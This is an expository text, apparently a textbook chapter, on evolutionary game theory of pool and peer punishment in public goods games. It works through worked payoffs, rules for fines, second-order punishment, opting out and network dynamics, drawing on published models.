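Under peer punishment, individuals see who has defected and then pay to fine each defector. Under pool punishment, they pay into a common fund before anyone can defect. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) compare the fund to a police force, whereas peer punishers take the law into their own hands. They note that many small-scale societies hire an enforcer. They also cite Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*, which describes people who share mountain meadows, irrigation systems or inshore fisheries and pay to enforce their own rules.

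The timing determines what punishment costs. In the version of peer punishment that Wang and colleagues use, a punisher pays α for each defecting co-player. With α=0.7 and four co-players, the cost ranges from 0 if all of them contribute to 2.8 if all of them defect. A pool punisher pays 0.7 however many defect. With these values, peer punishment costs less on average than pool punishment when defectors make up less than a quarter of the population, and more when they exceed a quarter.

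Pool punishment therefore looks most wasteful when no defectors are left. In the running example (k=4, r=3, c=1), five peer punishers earn 2 each, the same as five cooperators, because they have nobody to punish. Five pool punishers earn 1.3 each.

In return, the fee shows who supports enforcement. When everyone contributes to the public good, peer punishers and cooperators behave identically. Sigmund and colleagues point out that the number of cooperators can then grow by chance until too few punishers are left to deter defectors. Pool punishers must pay even when there are no defectors, so anyone who can see the fund's accounts knows who hasn't paid. Besides fining defectors, the fund can then fine cooperators for not paying, which is known as second-order punishment.

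### The payoffs

Suppose a player's co-players include k_C cooperators and k_O pool punishers, and the rest are defectors. Without second-order punishment, the payoffs are

payoff to C = rc(k_C + k_O + 1)/(k+1) − c

payoff to O = rc(k_C + k_O + 1)/(k+1) − c − α

payoff to D = rc(k_C + k_O)/(k+1) − F(k_O)

Here F(k_O) is the fine on a defector with k_O punishing co-players. Nobody receives the fines, so they are a loss to the group. The payoffs to C and O are linear in the numbers of co-players. So if the fee is fixed, the game is additive exactly when each additional punisher changes the fine by the same amount, possibly zero.

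With second-order punishment, a cooperator also pays a fine. Sigmund and colleagues set this fine equal to a defector's. In other models it is smaller, because a cooperator has at least contributed to the public good.

### Four rules for the fine

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, the fine is proportional to the number of pool punishers. Let each punisher add β/k to it, so that a defector whose co-players are all punishers pays β. With β=5, each punisher adds 1.25. The five-player game is then the sum of four two-player games with these payoffs:

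| Payoff per game | Against C | Against D | Against O |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | −0.65 |
| O | 0.325 | −0.275 | 0.325 |

The fee of 0.7 appears as a cost of 0.175 in each game, so paying through a fund does not in itself create a higher-order interaction.

The interaction comes from the rule in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011), which Wang and colleagues also use. A defector pays the full fine β if the group contains at least one pool punisher and nothing otherwise, but every punisher still pays the full fee.

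Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, object to the proportional rule because it makes the penalty for an offence depend on the institution's wealth. They call this "overpunishment" and use a fixed fine instead. They also assume that an institution is expensive to set up, so it can fine people only if at least M players in the group pay for it. If there are fewer than M punishers, each pays α but nobody is fined. If there are M or more, they share a total cost of Mα. With M=3 and α=0.7, each pays 0.7 if there are three punishers, about 0.53 if there are four, and 0.42 if there are five. Setting M=1 restores the rule that one punisher is enough, except that the fee falls as more people pay.

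In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012), the fund fines defectors throughout the population, whether or not their group contains a punisher. The fine is therefore constant, and the payoffs are additive. The number of punishers affects the fund's balance instead of the fine. Perc calls punishment sustainable if the fees of all punishers cover the cost of punishing all free-riders. He lets the fund keep imposing fines when its balance is negative, reasoning that an institution might survive for a while on loans or lobbying.

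| Rule | Fine on a defector | Additive? | Similar institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | βk_O/k | Yes | A police force that patrols more as its budget grows |
| One is enough | β if k_O is at least 1 | No | A guard whom a single farmer could afford to hire |
| Minimum number | β if k_O is at least M | No | A court that cannot open until it has covered its fixed costs |
| Population-wide | β | Yes | A national tax authority |

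Szolnoki and colleagues have the police and the justice system in mind, but a single taxpayer cannot pay for either. Their rule better describes enforcement that is cheap compared with one person's fee. It also assumes that the fund catches every defector.

If we drop that assumption, the proportional rule and the one-is-enough rule turn out to be two ends of a range. Suppose each fee pays for one inspection, which catches a given defector with probability q, and a defector who is caught pays β only once. The expected fine is

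β[1 − (1−q)^k_O]

With q=1, one punisher is enough. When q is very small, the expected fine is almost proportional to the number of punishers, because two inspections rarely catch the same defector. With q=0.25 and β=5, one to four punishers produce expected fines of 1.25, 2.19, 2.89 and 3.42. Each punisher adds less than the one before, so the game is not additive, but it is much closer to additive than with q=1. The strength of the higher-order interaction in a real institution would therefore depend partly on how good the institution is at catching defectors.

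### One punisher among four defectors

Under the one-is-enough rule with β=5, suppose a group has one punisher and four defectors. The punisher pays 1 to contribute and 0.7 to the fund. The contribution returns 0.6 to every member, so the punisher ends up with −1.1. Each defector gets 0.6 and pays a fine of 5, ending up with −4.4. The 0.7 payment to the fund thus leads to 20 in total fines. If the punisher had defected too, all five would have earned 0, so everyone is worse off, including the punisher.

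The punisher still earns more than the four defectors in its group, as it does under this rule whenever β exceeds c+α, here 1.7. If players copied the highest earner in their own group, punishment would spread from this group. In a large well-mixed population, however, a rare punisher competes with defectors who nearly all belong to groups without a punisher and earn 0. Under the proportional rule, the punisher would earn less than the defectors even within its own group, because each defector would pay only 1.25 and end up with −0.65.

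The next table shows what a defector gains by becoming a punisher when all its co-players defect. The bottom row uses Ishikawa and Fontanari's rule with M=3.

| Punishing co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fine | −1.10 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 2.65 | 3.90 |
| One is enough | −1.10 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Three needed, cost shared | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 4.08 | 4.18 |

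All three rows start with the same loss, because punishers never pay the fine that their own fee makes possible. They gain by escaping the fine that other punishers would have imposed on them. In the bottom row, the third punisher makes enforcement possible but still loses 1.1 by joining. Even when one punisher is enough to have every defector fined, a defector gains by becoming a punisher only if at least one other punisher is already there.

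A cooperator has even less reason to switch to punishing, since cooperators don't pay the fine. In a group of four cooperators and one defector, if one cooperator becomes a punisher, its payoff falls from 1.4 to 0.7 and the defector's falls from 2.4 to −2.6.

### How does this differ from the volunteer's dilemma?

In the volunteer's dilemma, too, one person is enough to provide the good for the whole group. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, point out that if the good is worth more to every player than what they give up by volunteering, a group with exactly one volunteer is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by switching alone. The volunteer would lose the good by stopping, and the others already have it without volunteering.

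A group with one pool punisher and four defectors is not in equilibrium. The punisher would gain 1.1 by defecting, and any defector would gain 3.9 by becoming a second punisher. The first punisher loses and later ones gain, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, which rewards the first volunteer and makes further ones unnecessary.

*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes an experiment in which a fine of this kind becomes a volunteer's dilemma because victims can recover their own losses. One member of a group of four can steal half of what each of the other three has. Each victim then decides whether to pay to reclaim the money, and if at least one does, everyone gets their original endowment back. In the second half of the experiment, the thief also pays a penalty, which is the same however many victims act. Acting can be worthwhile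 for a victim if nobody else does, because the victim recovers a personal loss, whereas a pool punisher in the model above recovers nothing.

The victims in this experiment pay after the theft, as peer punishers do. In a punishment system, paying in advance and needing only one punisher can therefore each occur without the other.

### Do defectors respond to punishment?

Raihani and Bshary (2011), in *The evolution of punishment in n-player public goods games*, argue that punishment can itself be a volunteer's dilemma, where a player can benefit from punishing if nobody else does. The calculation for one punisher among four defectors seems to contradict this, but it assumes that the defectors keep defecting.

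Suppose instead that the other players can see whether the fund contains money before deciding whether to contribute. Contributing has a net cost of 0.4, so anyone facing a fine of 5 does better to contribute. A responsive player contributes when the group has a punisher and defects when it does not. If everyone except the punishers is responsive, one punisher is enough to make the whole group contribute. Punishers then earn 1.3 and the others 2, compared with 0 for everyone without a punisher. The table shows the gain from becoming a punisher under the one-is-enough rule, with fixed and with responsive defectors.

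| Punishing co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other players always defect | −1.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Other players respond | 1.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The fee and the fine are the same in both rows, but every sign is reversed. The bottom row is a volunteer's dilemma, in which a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers is possible. A lone punisher comes out ahead if at least two of the four defectors start contributing. A delayed response can also be enough. If all four defect in the first round and contribute from then on, the punisher loses 1.1 in that round, gains 1.3 in each later round, and is ahead after two rounds.

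*When Punishment Pays* (Roberts 2013) also assumes that defectors respond to punishment. Two players are in a group with a defector. Punishing costs p and makes the defector more cooperative, which is worth s to each of the two. If a second act of punishment has as much effect as the first, and s exceeds p, punishing benefits a player whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma about who should punish. If one punisher is enough, so that a second act has no further effect, punishing benefits a player only when the other does not punish. Punishment is therefore a volunteer's dilemma only if defectors respond and extra punishers add little.

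Roberts calculates that the return on punishment can be large. In a typical experiment, three players share contributions that have been doubled, and a punisher pays 1 to take 3 from a defector. Each unit the defector contributes has a net cost of a third of a unit and gives each of the others two thirds. If the defector responds to a loss of 3 by accepting 3 in net costs, the defector contributes nine units over the remaining rounds, which brings the punisher 6. Even if retaliation makes both sides lose 1, the punisher still gets back 2. Both figures assume that enough rounds remain and that the defector responds in full.

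*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes two functions of punishment. Punishment can reduce free-riders' fitness relative to punishers', or it can recruit free-riders' labour. Only the first is possible in the models of Szolnoki and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, because a defector's strategy is fixed during the game. A fine can reduce defection in these models only by lowering defectors' payoffs, which makes defectors more likely to copy other players and other players less likely to copy them.

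Roberts's calculation requires punished defectors to start cooperating, but it is not at all clear that real defectors do. People usually cooperate more in experiments where punishment is possible, but Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, caution that this does not show that punished defectors become cooperators, because many participants contribute more when others do. Among experiments with pairs and larger groups that took account of this, several found that being punished had no additional effect, and some others found that it made people less cooperative. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, found that defectors in a repeated two-player game were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well did not help, and under some circumstances it made them more likely to defect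 and retaliate.

This evidence seriously weakens the claim that peer punishers gain back at least as much as they give up by punishing. It is weaker evidence against a fund, because a fund can deter people before they defect and so does not have to change the behaviour of those it has already fined. A defector fined by an institution also may not know whom to retaliate against. Raihani and Bshary themselves suggest that institutions could make punishment more effective by removing the suspicion that punishers are trying to get ahead of those they punish.

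Even if defectors do respond, somebody has to punish them first. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports an experiment in which one person was enough to sanction a norm violator. Participants were less willing to punish in larger groups, as one would expect if each was counting on the others. When punishing cost one member less than the rest, groups tended to leave it to that person without needing to discuss it. Some people may never punish. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) studied about 2,000 people in Britain and the United States across six economic games, and the most common strategy was never to punish.

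## Can pool punishers persist in a well-mixed population?

A rare pool punisher among defectors pays a fee to fund fines but gains nothing from them. Enough punishers can overcome this problem by displacing the defectors. Among cooperators, punishers are at a disadvantage because they pay a fee that cooperators don't. This disadvantage remains however many punishers there are, unless the fund also fines cooperators.

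### Punishers against defectors

Suppose a population contains only punishers (O) and defectors (D), with the values used so far (k=4, r=3, c=1, α=0.7), and one punisher in a group is enough for defectors to be fined. As before, a defector that becomes a punisher loses c + α − rc/(k+1) = 1.1, but avoids the fine β if at least one co-player punishes.

If β is below 1.1, switching never pays and defectors take over. If β is higher, the gains change sign once, from minus to plus, so by the sign-change rule there is one unstable mixture. A defector meets no punisher with probability x_D^k, which makes the average gain

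β(1 − x_D^k) − [c + α − rc/(k+1)]

Setting this to zero gives the threshold, which Wang and colleagues also derive:

x_D^k = 1 − [c + α − rc/(k+1)]/β

Punishers spread only if they start above 46% of the population when β=1.2, or above 6% when β=5. The threshold approaches zero as the fine grows but never reaches it, so a population of all defectors is stable against a few punishers at any fine.

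The table compares the rule with two additive rules to show how much of this is due to the nonlinear fine. Here, x is the share of punishers.

| Rule | Average fine | Threshold, β=1.2 | Threshold, β=5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, reaching β if all co-players punish | βx | 92% | 22% |
| One is enough | β[1 − (1−x)⁴] | 46% | 6.0% |
| Each punisher adds β | 4βx | 23% | 5.5% |

The nonlinear fine makes it much easier for punishers to get started than a proportional fine with the same maximum does, but harder than an additive fine in which the first punisher has the same effect. Whether the higher-order interaction helps punishers therefore depends on whether the comparison holds the maximum fine or the first punisher's effect equal. At β=5 the additive fine has hardly any advantage, because the threshold is so low that two punishers rarely land in the same group.

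All three rules produce two stable states separated by a threshold, so observing such a threshold is not evidence of a higher-order interaction. Measuring how the threshold changes with the fine, β, would be more informative. Under either additive rule, the threshold is inversely proportional to β, so cutting the fine from 5 to 1.2 multiplies the threshold by about 4.2. Under the one-is-enough rule, the same cut multiplies it by 7.7.

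### What happens when cooperators are present?

A punisher earns α less than a cooperator (C) in every group. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of two strategies' shares grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the difference in their average payoffs. Hence

x_O/x_C = (initial ratio) × e^(−αt)

With α=0.7, the number of punishers per cooperator halves about once per unit of time. The share of cooperators cannot exceed 1, so the share of punishers must go to zero.

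The average fine then goes to zero as well, because it cannot exceed the largest possible fine times the chance of meeting a punisher, and this chance goes to zero. Defectors' payoff exceeds cooperators' by 0.4 minus the average fine, so defectors eventually earn more and take over. Sigmund and colleagues reach this conclusion for a proportional fine and Wang and colleagues for the one-is-enough rule, but the argument holds for any fine that vanishes when there are no punishers. The shape of the fine only affects when the collapse begins. With β=5, defectors start to increase relative to cooperators once punishers fall below 8% under the proportional rule and below 2.1% under the one-is-enough rule.

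The collapse can take a long time. Suppose a population starts with 98% punishers, 1% cooperators and 1% defectors, again with β=5 and one punisher enough. Cooperators outnumber punishers after about 7 units of time, when defectors have almost vanished. Defectors reach their lowest share, roughly 3 in 10^18, around time 12, and do not become as common as cooperators until about time 115. In any real population, the last defector would have disappeared long before then, leaving only cooperators until somebody tried defecting again.

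In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of finite populations of up to 20,000, cooperators often took over under conditions where the replicator equation predicts that defectors win. Cooperators did so most reliably when they were rare at the start, because punishers last longer and remove defectors more thoroughly when there are fewer cooperators. But a single defector can invade the resulting population, so Ishikawa and Fontanari do not regard this as a robust way to maintain cooperation.

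Under Perc's population-wide rule, the fine continues even without any punishers, so a fine above 0.4 would keep defectors out permanently. But punishers would still disappear, leaving nobody to pay for the fines.

A nonlinear public good does not allow punishers to persist either. They receive the same benefit as cooperators, whatever the shape of the benefit function, so the two payoffs still differ by α. A nonlinear good can, however, sustain cooperation without punishers. In the earlier example of synergy (w=2, r=0.5), a population of cooperators is stable against defectors, so punishers could drive out the defectors and then be replaced by cooperators without defection returning.

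Anything that keeps defectors rare also lowers the cost of peer punishment, whereas a pool punisher's fee stays the same. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, let the multiplication factor rise with the number of contributors and find that this partly mitigates second-order free-riding under some conditions.

### Fining cooperators as well

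Now add second-order punishment, and suppose cooperators pay the same β as defectors if at least one co-player punishes. A cooperator who becomes a punisher then loses α with no punishing co-player and gains β − α with one or more. The threshold against cooperators is

(1 − x_O)^k = 1 − α/β

With β=5, punishers now displace cooperators once they exceed 3.7% of the population. Against defectors they still need 6.0%, because a defector gives up more payoff than a cooperator does by becoming a punisher. In a population with all three strategies, punishers grow if they start above 6.0% and decline if they start below 3.7%. Between these thresholds, whether they grow depends on how many of the others are defectors.

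All-O is now stable, but all-D is too. Cooperators always earn 0.4 less than defectors here because both pay the same fine, so cooperators eventually disappear, leaving only punishers or only defectors. Second-order punishment protects a fund that already has enough supporters, but it doesn't help the first few punishers become established.

The fund might reasonably fine cooperators less than defectors. To protect the punishers, the fine on cooperators must still exceed the fee, which here is 14% of a defector's fine. If the fund fines cooperators 1.0, or 20% of a defector's fine, punishers must make up 26% of the population to displace them, instead of the 3.7% needed when the fines are equal. Cooperators are then harder to displace than defectors.

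An old objection to second-order punishment is that it invites third-order free-riders, who punish defectors but not those who fail to punish, and so on without end. The objection is weaker against pool punishment than against peer punishment, because failing to pay into the pool is visible even when nobody defects. In these models, a single fee also funds the fines on both defectors and those who don't pay into the pool, so nobody can support fining defectors without also supporting fines on non-payers.

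### Opting out

Sigmund and colleagues argued in 2010 that pool punishment can begin, even when all-D is stable against a few punishers, if players can stay out of the game. They add non-participants, who earn a fixed income like the loners described earlier. In their main example, groups of five are drawn from a population of 100, with r=3 and c=1. A non-participant earns 1. Each punisher pays a fee of 0.7 and adds 0.7 to the fine on every defector, so a defector among four punishers pays β=2.8. A contribution benefits only the other players, and a lone participant earns the same as a non-participant.

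Their simplest results assume that players always copy someone who earns more and very rarely try a new strategy. Everyone therefore almost always uses the same strategy. Occasionally one player tries a different one, which either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next one arises. The long-run outcome then depends only on which strategies can replace which others.

| Current population | Payoff | Newcomers that can take over |
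|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2 | Defectors |
| Defectors | 0 | Non-participants |
| Non-participants | 1 | Cooperators or punishers, each with probability 1/2 |
| Punishers, without second-order punishment | 1.3 | Cooperators |
| Punishers, with second-order punishment | 1.3 | None |

Non-participants take over from defectors because they earn 1 and defectors earn 0. In the third row, a single contributor among non-participants has nobody to play with and earns 1 like everyone else, so chance determines whether it disappears or someone copies it. Once there are two contributors, they sometimes meet in a group and benefit from each other's contributions, so they earn more than non-participants and spread.

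Without second-order punishment, the population cycles from cooperators to defectors to non-participants and back. In about half of these cycles, it passes through punishers on the way from non-participants to cooperators. Each stage lasts equally long on average, so the long-run shares of cooperators, defectors, non-participants and punishers are 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Punishers persist in this sense, but they are the rarest of the four.

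With second-order punishment, no newcomer can take over from the punishers. Punishers earn 1.3, while a cooperator among them would earn −0.8 and a defector 0.2. The cycle stops the first time that punishers rather than cooperators replace the non-participants, and the long-run share of punishers is 100%. The freedom to stay out thus helps to establish a system that fines everyone who takes part without paying the punishment fee. Sigmund and colleagues add that second-order punishment may raise this fee, but that the result holds as long as punishers still earn more than non-participants. With these values, the fee could rise to just under 1.

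### Pool punishers against peer punishers

Sigmund and colleagues also let the two kinds of punishers compete. Each peer punisher takes 0.7 from every defector in the group and loses 0.7 for each one. The table gives the long-run shares from their formulas for a population of 100. The last column follows from these shares and the payoff in each uniform population.

| Available punishment | C | D | Non-participants | Pool punishers | Peer punishers | Average payoff |
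|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – | 1.00 |
| Pool | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | – | 1.04 |
| Pool, second-order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 1.30 |
| Peer | 2% | 2% | 2% | – | 94% | 1.94 |
| Both | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.95 |
| Both, second-order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.30 |

Peer punishers do well without second-order punishment because cooperators have no advantage over them when nobody defects. A lone cooperator takes over a population of peer punishers only by chance, with probability 1/100, but is certain to take over a population of pool punishers. When cooperators take over, defectors replace them, non-participants then replace the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

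Second-order punishment makes no difference to peer punishers on their own, but it determines the outcome when they compete with pool punishers, because peer punishers don't pay into the fund and are fined for it. The peer punishers' regime still breaks down from time to time. Each time another strategy then replaces non-participants, there is a one in three chance that it is pool punishment, which no other strategy can displace when second-order punishment is allowed. The population ends up with a stable institution but a lower average payoff, 1.3 instead of almost 2, because everyone keeps paying the fee when there is nobody left to fine.

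These results also hold approximately outside the limiting case. Sigmund and colleagues ran simulations in which they varied how often players try a random strategy. When about one update in a hundred is random, peer punishment already collapses and most players stay out. Pool punishment with second-order fines survives much more random behaviour before it too gives way to non-participation.

### What would change if one punisher were enough?

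Sigmund and colleagues use the proportional rule, so the fines in their model are additive within a group of a given size. A contributor in their game gets nothing back from its own contribution, so a fine must exceed 1.7, the contribution plus the fee, to protect punishers from defectors. The proportional fine reaches 2.8 when all four co-players punish, which is enough. Under the one-is-enough rule, which makes the interaction higher-order, a fine of 0.7 would be far too low, and defectors would displace punishers directly.

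If the single fine is above 1.7, however, the long-run shares are the same as before. They depend only on which newcomers can take over which uniform population, and the new rule doesn't change that. A lone punisher among defectors still loses, as does a lone defector among punishers, and the higher-order interaction affects only the mixtures between these two extremes.

What happens in between does matter if participation is compulsory. Sigmund and colleagues report that only defectors remain in the long run, because nobody can escape from all-D by staying out. They note in a later review that, with second-order punishment, all-D and all-O both attract the population, but the population almost never leaves all-D.

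Whether defectors win here depends on the fine as well as on compulsion. If players sometimes copy others who earn less, the population can in principle leave either state. Let s be the strength of imitation, which is 0 if copying ignores payoffs and large if players nearly always copy higher earners. From the formula of Sigmund and colleagues for the chance that a newcomer takes over, it follows that

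(time spent in all-O)/(time spent in all-D) = e^(sA)

A is the punishers' payoff advantage over defectors, summed over every possible number of punishers from 1 to 99. It is −31.3 with the proportional fine and +52.7 with a single fine of 2.8 that one punisher is enough to impose. At s=0.1, the population would therefore spend 23 times as long in all-D as in all-O with the proportional fine, and about 190 times as long in all-O as in all-D with the single fine.

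This is because the one-is-enough rule imposes nearly the full fine in most mixtures, while the proportional rule imposes only half of it on average. Punishers are favoured when the maximum fine exceeds about 2.1 under the one-is-enough rule and about 3.4 under the proportional rule. A larger proportional fine would therefore have the same effect, so the higher-order interaction is not essential here either.

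The long-run ratio is of limited practical use when imitation is strong. At s=1, a lone punisher's chance of taking over a population of defectors is less than one in a million, even under the more favourable rule, so a compulsory game that starts in all-D would stay there for any period of practical interest.

### Does opting out work in large populations?

Chance plays a large part in these results. Punishers get started because the population sometimes consists entirely of non-participants, and the next newcomer may be a punisher. In a very large population, cooperators never disappear completely, so the first punishers always have to compete with them.

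*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) studies an infinite population in which contributors do share in the return on their own contributions. Without punishers, cooperators, defectors and non-participants cycle indefinitely. A few pool punishers cannot invade this cycle, even if they fine cooperators. Over a full cycle, a cooperator's average payoff equals the population's, since cooperators end up as common as they began. A rare punisher earns the same minus the fee, and cooperators are fined too rarely to close that gap. All-O is stable once established, so the outcome depends on the initial mix of strategies, as in the compulsory game.

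Sigmund and colleagues find a similar result for infinite populations when a contribution benefits only others. With second-order punishment, the population ends up either all punishers or all non-participants, depending on where it begins, but without it the population always returns to non-participation.

Sasaki and colleagues propose another way for pool punishers to spread. They add rewarders, who pay into a fund that rewards everyone who contributes to the public good, with a bonus for pool punishers. Rewarders can spread when rare, and the bonus then lets punishers spread among them. Once punishers are common, they no longer need the rewards, and the rewarders disappear. This works even when participation is compulsory, which matters for problems such as climate change, where hardly anyone can opt out. However, it requires an outside source to top up the fund.

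### Institutions that need several punishers

If a fund needs a minimum number of supporters before it can fine anyone, it is even harder for punishers to become established. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that all-D is always stable in this case, and that all-O is also stable if the fines are large enough relative to the shared cost. In one example, a group of ten needs two punishers. A lone punisher pays 1.5, while two or more split a total cost of 3. Defectors are fined 3 and cooperators 0.6. Punishers must then make up more than 24% of the population to displace defectors when there are no cooperators, and more than 51% to displace cooperators when there are no defectors.

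When everyone punishes in this example, they share the cost and each pays only 0.3, which is less than a cooperator's fine. If each paid the full 1.5, cooperators would displace the punishers.

Because of the gap between the two thresholds, replacing some of the initial defectors with cooperators can cause defectors to take over. Ishikawa and Fontanari show this with groups of 50, a minimum of ten punishers, the same individual fee and fines, and a population that starts with 25% punishers. If 10% of the population are cooperators and 65% defectors, punishers take over. If 30% are cooperators and 45% defectors, defectors do. An average group starts with 12.5 punishers, who share the cost and pay about 1.2 each. Including the contribution of 1, that is less than a defector's fine of 3 but twice a cooperator's fine. Punishers therefore gain on defectors but lose ground to cooperators, and if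 there are too many cooperators, the institution fails before the defectors are gone.

Punishers can also last for some time without second-order punishment if the fee is small. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) models a threshold public good inspired by climate agreements. In groups of four, at least three players must contribute a tenth of their endowment, or everyone risks losing what they have left. Punishers pay a further 3% of the endowment towards an institution that fines defectors 30%. A local institution needs a quarter of the group to be punishers, which here is one player, and a global institution needs a quarter of the population, which is 25 players out of 100.

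When the risk of loss is 20%, about 57% of groups reach the target with local institutions, compared with 0.05% with a global one. When the risk is 50%, both figures are above 95%. Institutions matter much more at low risk because, without fines, defecting then always gives a higher expected payoff than contributing. A contribution decides the outcome only if exactly two of the three co-players contribute, which happens in at most 4/9 of groups. At a risk of 20%, the expected benefit of contributing is therefore at most 8.9% of the endowment, less than the contribution of 10%. At a risk of 50%, the benefit can reach 22%, and cooperators and defectors can coexist without any institution.

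Local institutions do better because some can start before others. With 13% punishers in the population, a third of defectors have a punisher in their group, and the average fine equals the cost of contributing. A global institution with the same support would fine nobody. The advantage therefore comes partly from requiring only one supporter in a group of four, and partly from applying that requirement to each group separately.

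But even local punishers earn less than cooperators in every group, so the replicator equation would eliminate them in this model too. They persist because the fee is small, which leaves them only slightly worse off, and because each individual switches to a random strategy about one time in a hundred, which keeps introducing new punishers. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that neither kind of institution is robust to free-riding.

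## Can pool punishers persist on a network?

A few pool punishers can spread among defectors on a network if the fine is large enough, but in random groups they cannot spread at any fine. They can spread on a network because players copy their neighbours, and a punisher's neighbours are the defectors who pay the fines. Cooperators still earn more than punishers, so punishers do not take over permanently but persist in a cycle in which punishers displace defectors, cooperators displace punishers, and defectors displace cooperators.

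### How clusters form

Wang and colleagues study a very large network on which every player has k neighbours and takes part in k+1 games, one hosted by each neighbour and one by the player. At each step, under a rule called pairwise comparison, a random player compares total payoffs with one random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy. Selection is weak, so the chance of copying is close to one half and only slightly higher if the neighbour earns more.

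Even random copying produces clusters, because a player who copies a neighbour then has a neighbour with the same strategy. Pair approximation estimates how strong this clustering is. It keeps track of how often each pair of strategies is linked and ignores any larger pattern. When x_O is the share of punishers, it gives

chance that a punisher's neighbour is a punisher = 1/(k−1) + [(k−2)/(k−1)] × x_O

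chance that a defector's neighbour is a punisher = [(k−2)/(k−1)] × x_O

With k=4, each neighbour of a very rare punisher is therefore also a punisher with probability 1/3, so the punisher has 4/3 punishing neighbours on average. In a large well-mixed population, it would almost never meet another punisher.

Under pairwise comparison, a strategy spreads if its users earn more than their own neighbours do:

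dx_i/dt ∝ x_i × (average payoff of i-players − average payoff of their neighbours)

### Why clustering alone does not help cooperators

One might expect clusters to help cooperators even without punishment. In the running example (k=4, r=3, c=1), each contribution is worth 0.6 to every member of the group. A rare cooperator receives nine such shares on average:

- five from its own contributions, one in each of its five games
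- 8/3 from its 4/3 cooperating neighbours, each of whom shares two games with it
- 4/3 from cooperators two steps away, who share one game with it

That comes to 5.4, and subtracting 5 for its contributions leaves the cooperator with 0.4. This is more than the 0 that a distant defector earns, but the cooperator's neighbours also benefit from the cluster. They receive 17/3 shares on average, and only a third of these neighbours contribute, so their average payoff is about 1.73. Cooperators therefore tend to copy their neighbours, and cooperation declines.

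The gap of −1.33 is 10/3 times the gain from switching in a single game, which is −0.4. Wang and colleagues show that in the linear game the network changes only the speed of evolution, and cooperators still need r to exceed k+1. Sheng and colleagues got a lower threshold because in their method several co-players compete to be copied by the same player. A cooperator therefore competes mainly with players two steps away, who benefit less from its contributions.

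Pairwise comparison is therefore convenient for studying punishment, because under this rule the network does not change the competition between cooperators and defectors. Any difference between the network and random groups comes from the punishers.

### How large must the fine be?

When one punisher is enough to have every defector in the group fined, Wang and colleagues find that rare punishers invade a population of defectors if the fine exceeds

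β* = [(k+1)/2] × [c + α − rc/(k+1)]

The second bracket is the loss from becoming a punisher before counting any fines. With a fee of α=0.7, it is again 1.1, so β* is 2.75.

The factor (k+1)/2 can be explained by counting games, an argument that is not in the paper but reproduces its equation. A punisher loses 1.1 in each of five games, or 5.5. A defector next to a rare punisher pays the fine in two games, the one it hosts and the one the punisher hosts. Its other three games almost never include a punisher. Punishers therefore spread if 2β exceeds 5.5.

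The payoffs confirm this. A rare punisher receives the same nine shares as a rare cooperator but pays 1.7 per game, so it ends up with −3.1. Its neighbours would earn 0.57 on average without fines, but two thirds of them are defectors who pay 2β each, which lowers the average by 4β/3. At β=2.75, the neighbours also earn −3.1, and larger fines leave them worse off than the punisher. Punishers therefore spread even though distant defectors still earn 0, because nobody compares payoffs with distant players.

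If fines add up instead, the same defector pays three units on average, and the factor becomes (k+1)/3. The defector pays one unit in the game it hosts, where it meets one punisher. It pays an average of two units in the game the punisher hosts, where it meets that punisher and, on average, one more, because each of the punisher's three other neighbours is a punisher with probability 1/3. Wang and colleagues' general equation for additive games gives the same factor.

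| Rule for the fine | Average total paid by a defector next to a rare punisher | Punishers invade if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One punisher is enough | 2β | 2.75 |
| Each punisher adds β | 3β | 1.83 |
| Proportional, reaching β if all four co-players punish | 3β/4 | 7.33 |

As in random groups, punishers do worse under the nonlinear fine than under a rule where each of them adds the full β, but much better than under a proportional fine with the same maximum.

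The threshold β* rises with the number of neighbours k, because a defector next to a lone punisher is always fined in two games, while the punisher bears its costs in all k+1. With eight neighbours and the same return of 0.6 per contribution, β* is 4.95.

### What happens with weaker fines?

Below β*, punishers need a minimum share of the population to displace defectors, as they do in random groups. The same kind of counting gives this share. A defector next to a punisher pays for certain in two games, and in each of the other three with probability 1 − (1 − 2x_O/3)⁴. In a population without cooperators, punishers therefore grow if

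β × {2 + 3[1 − (1 − 2x_O/3)⁴]} > 5.5

This agrees with Wang and colleagues' equation for k=4. The table compares the share that punishers need on a network and in random groups.

| Fine (β) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 46% | 28% | 18% | 13% | 11% |
| Network | 58% | 28% | 10% | 3% | Any share |

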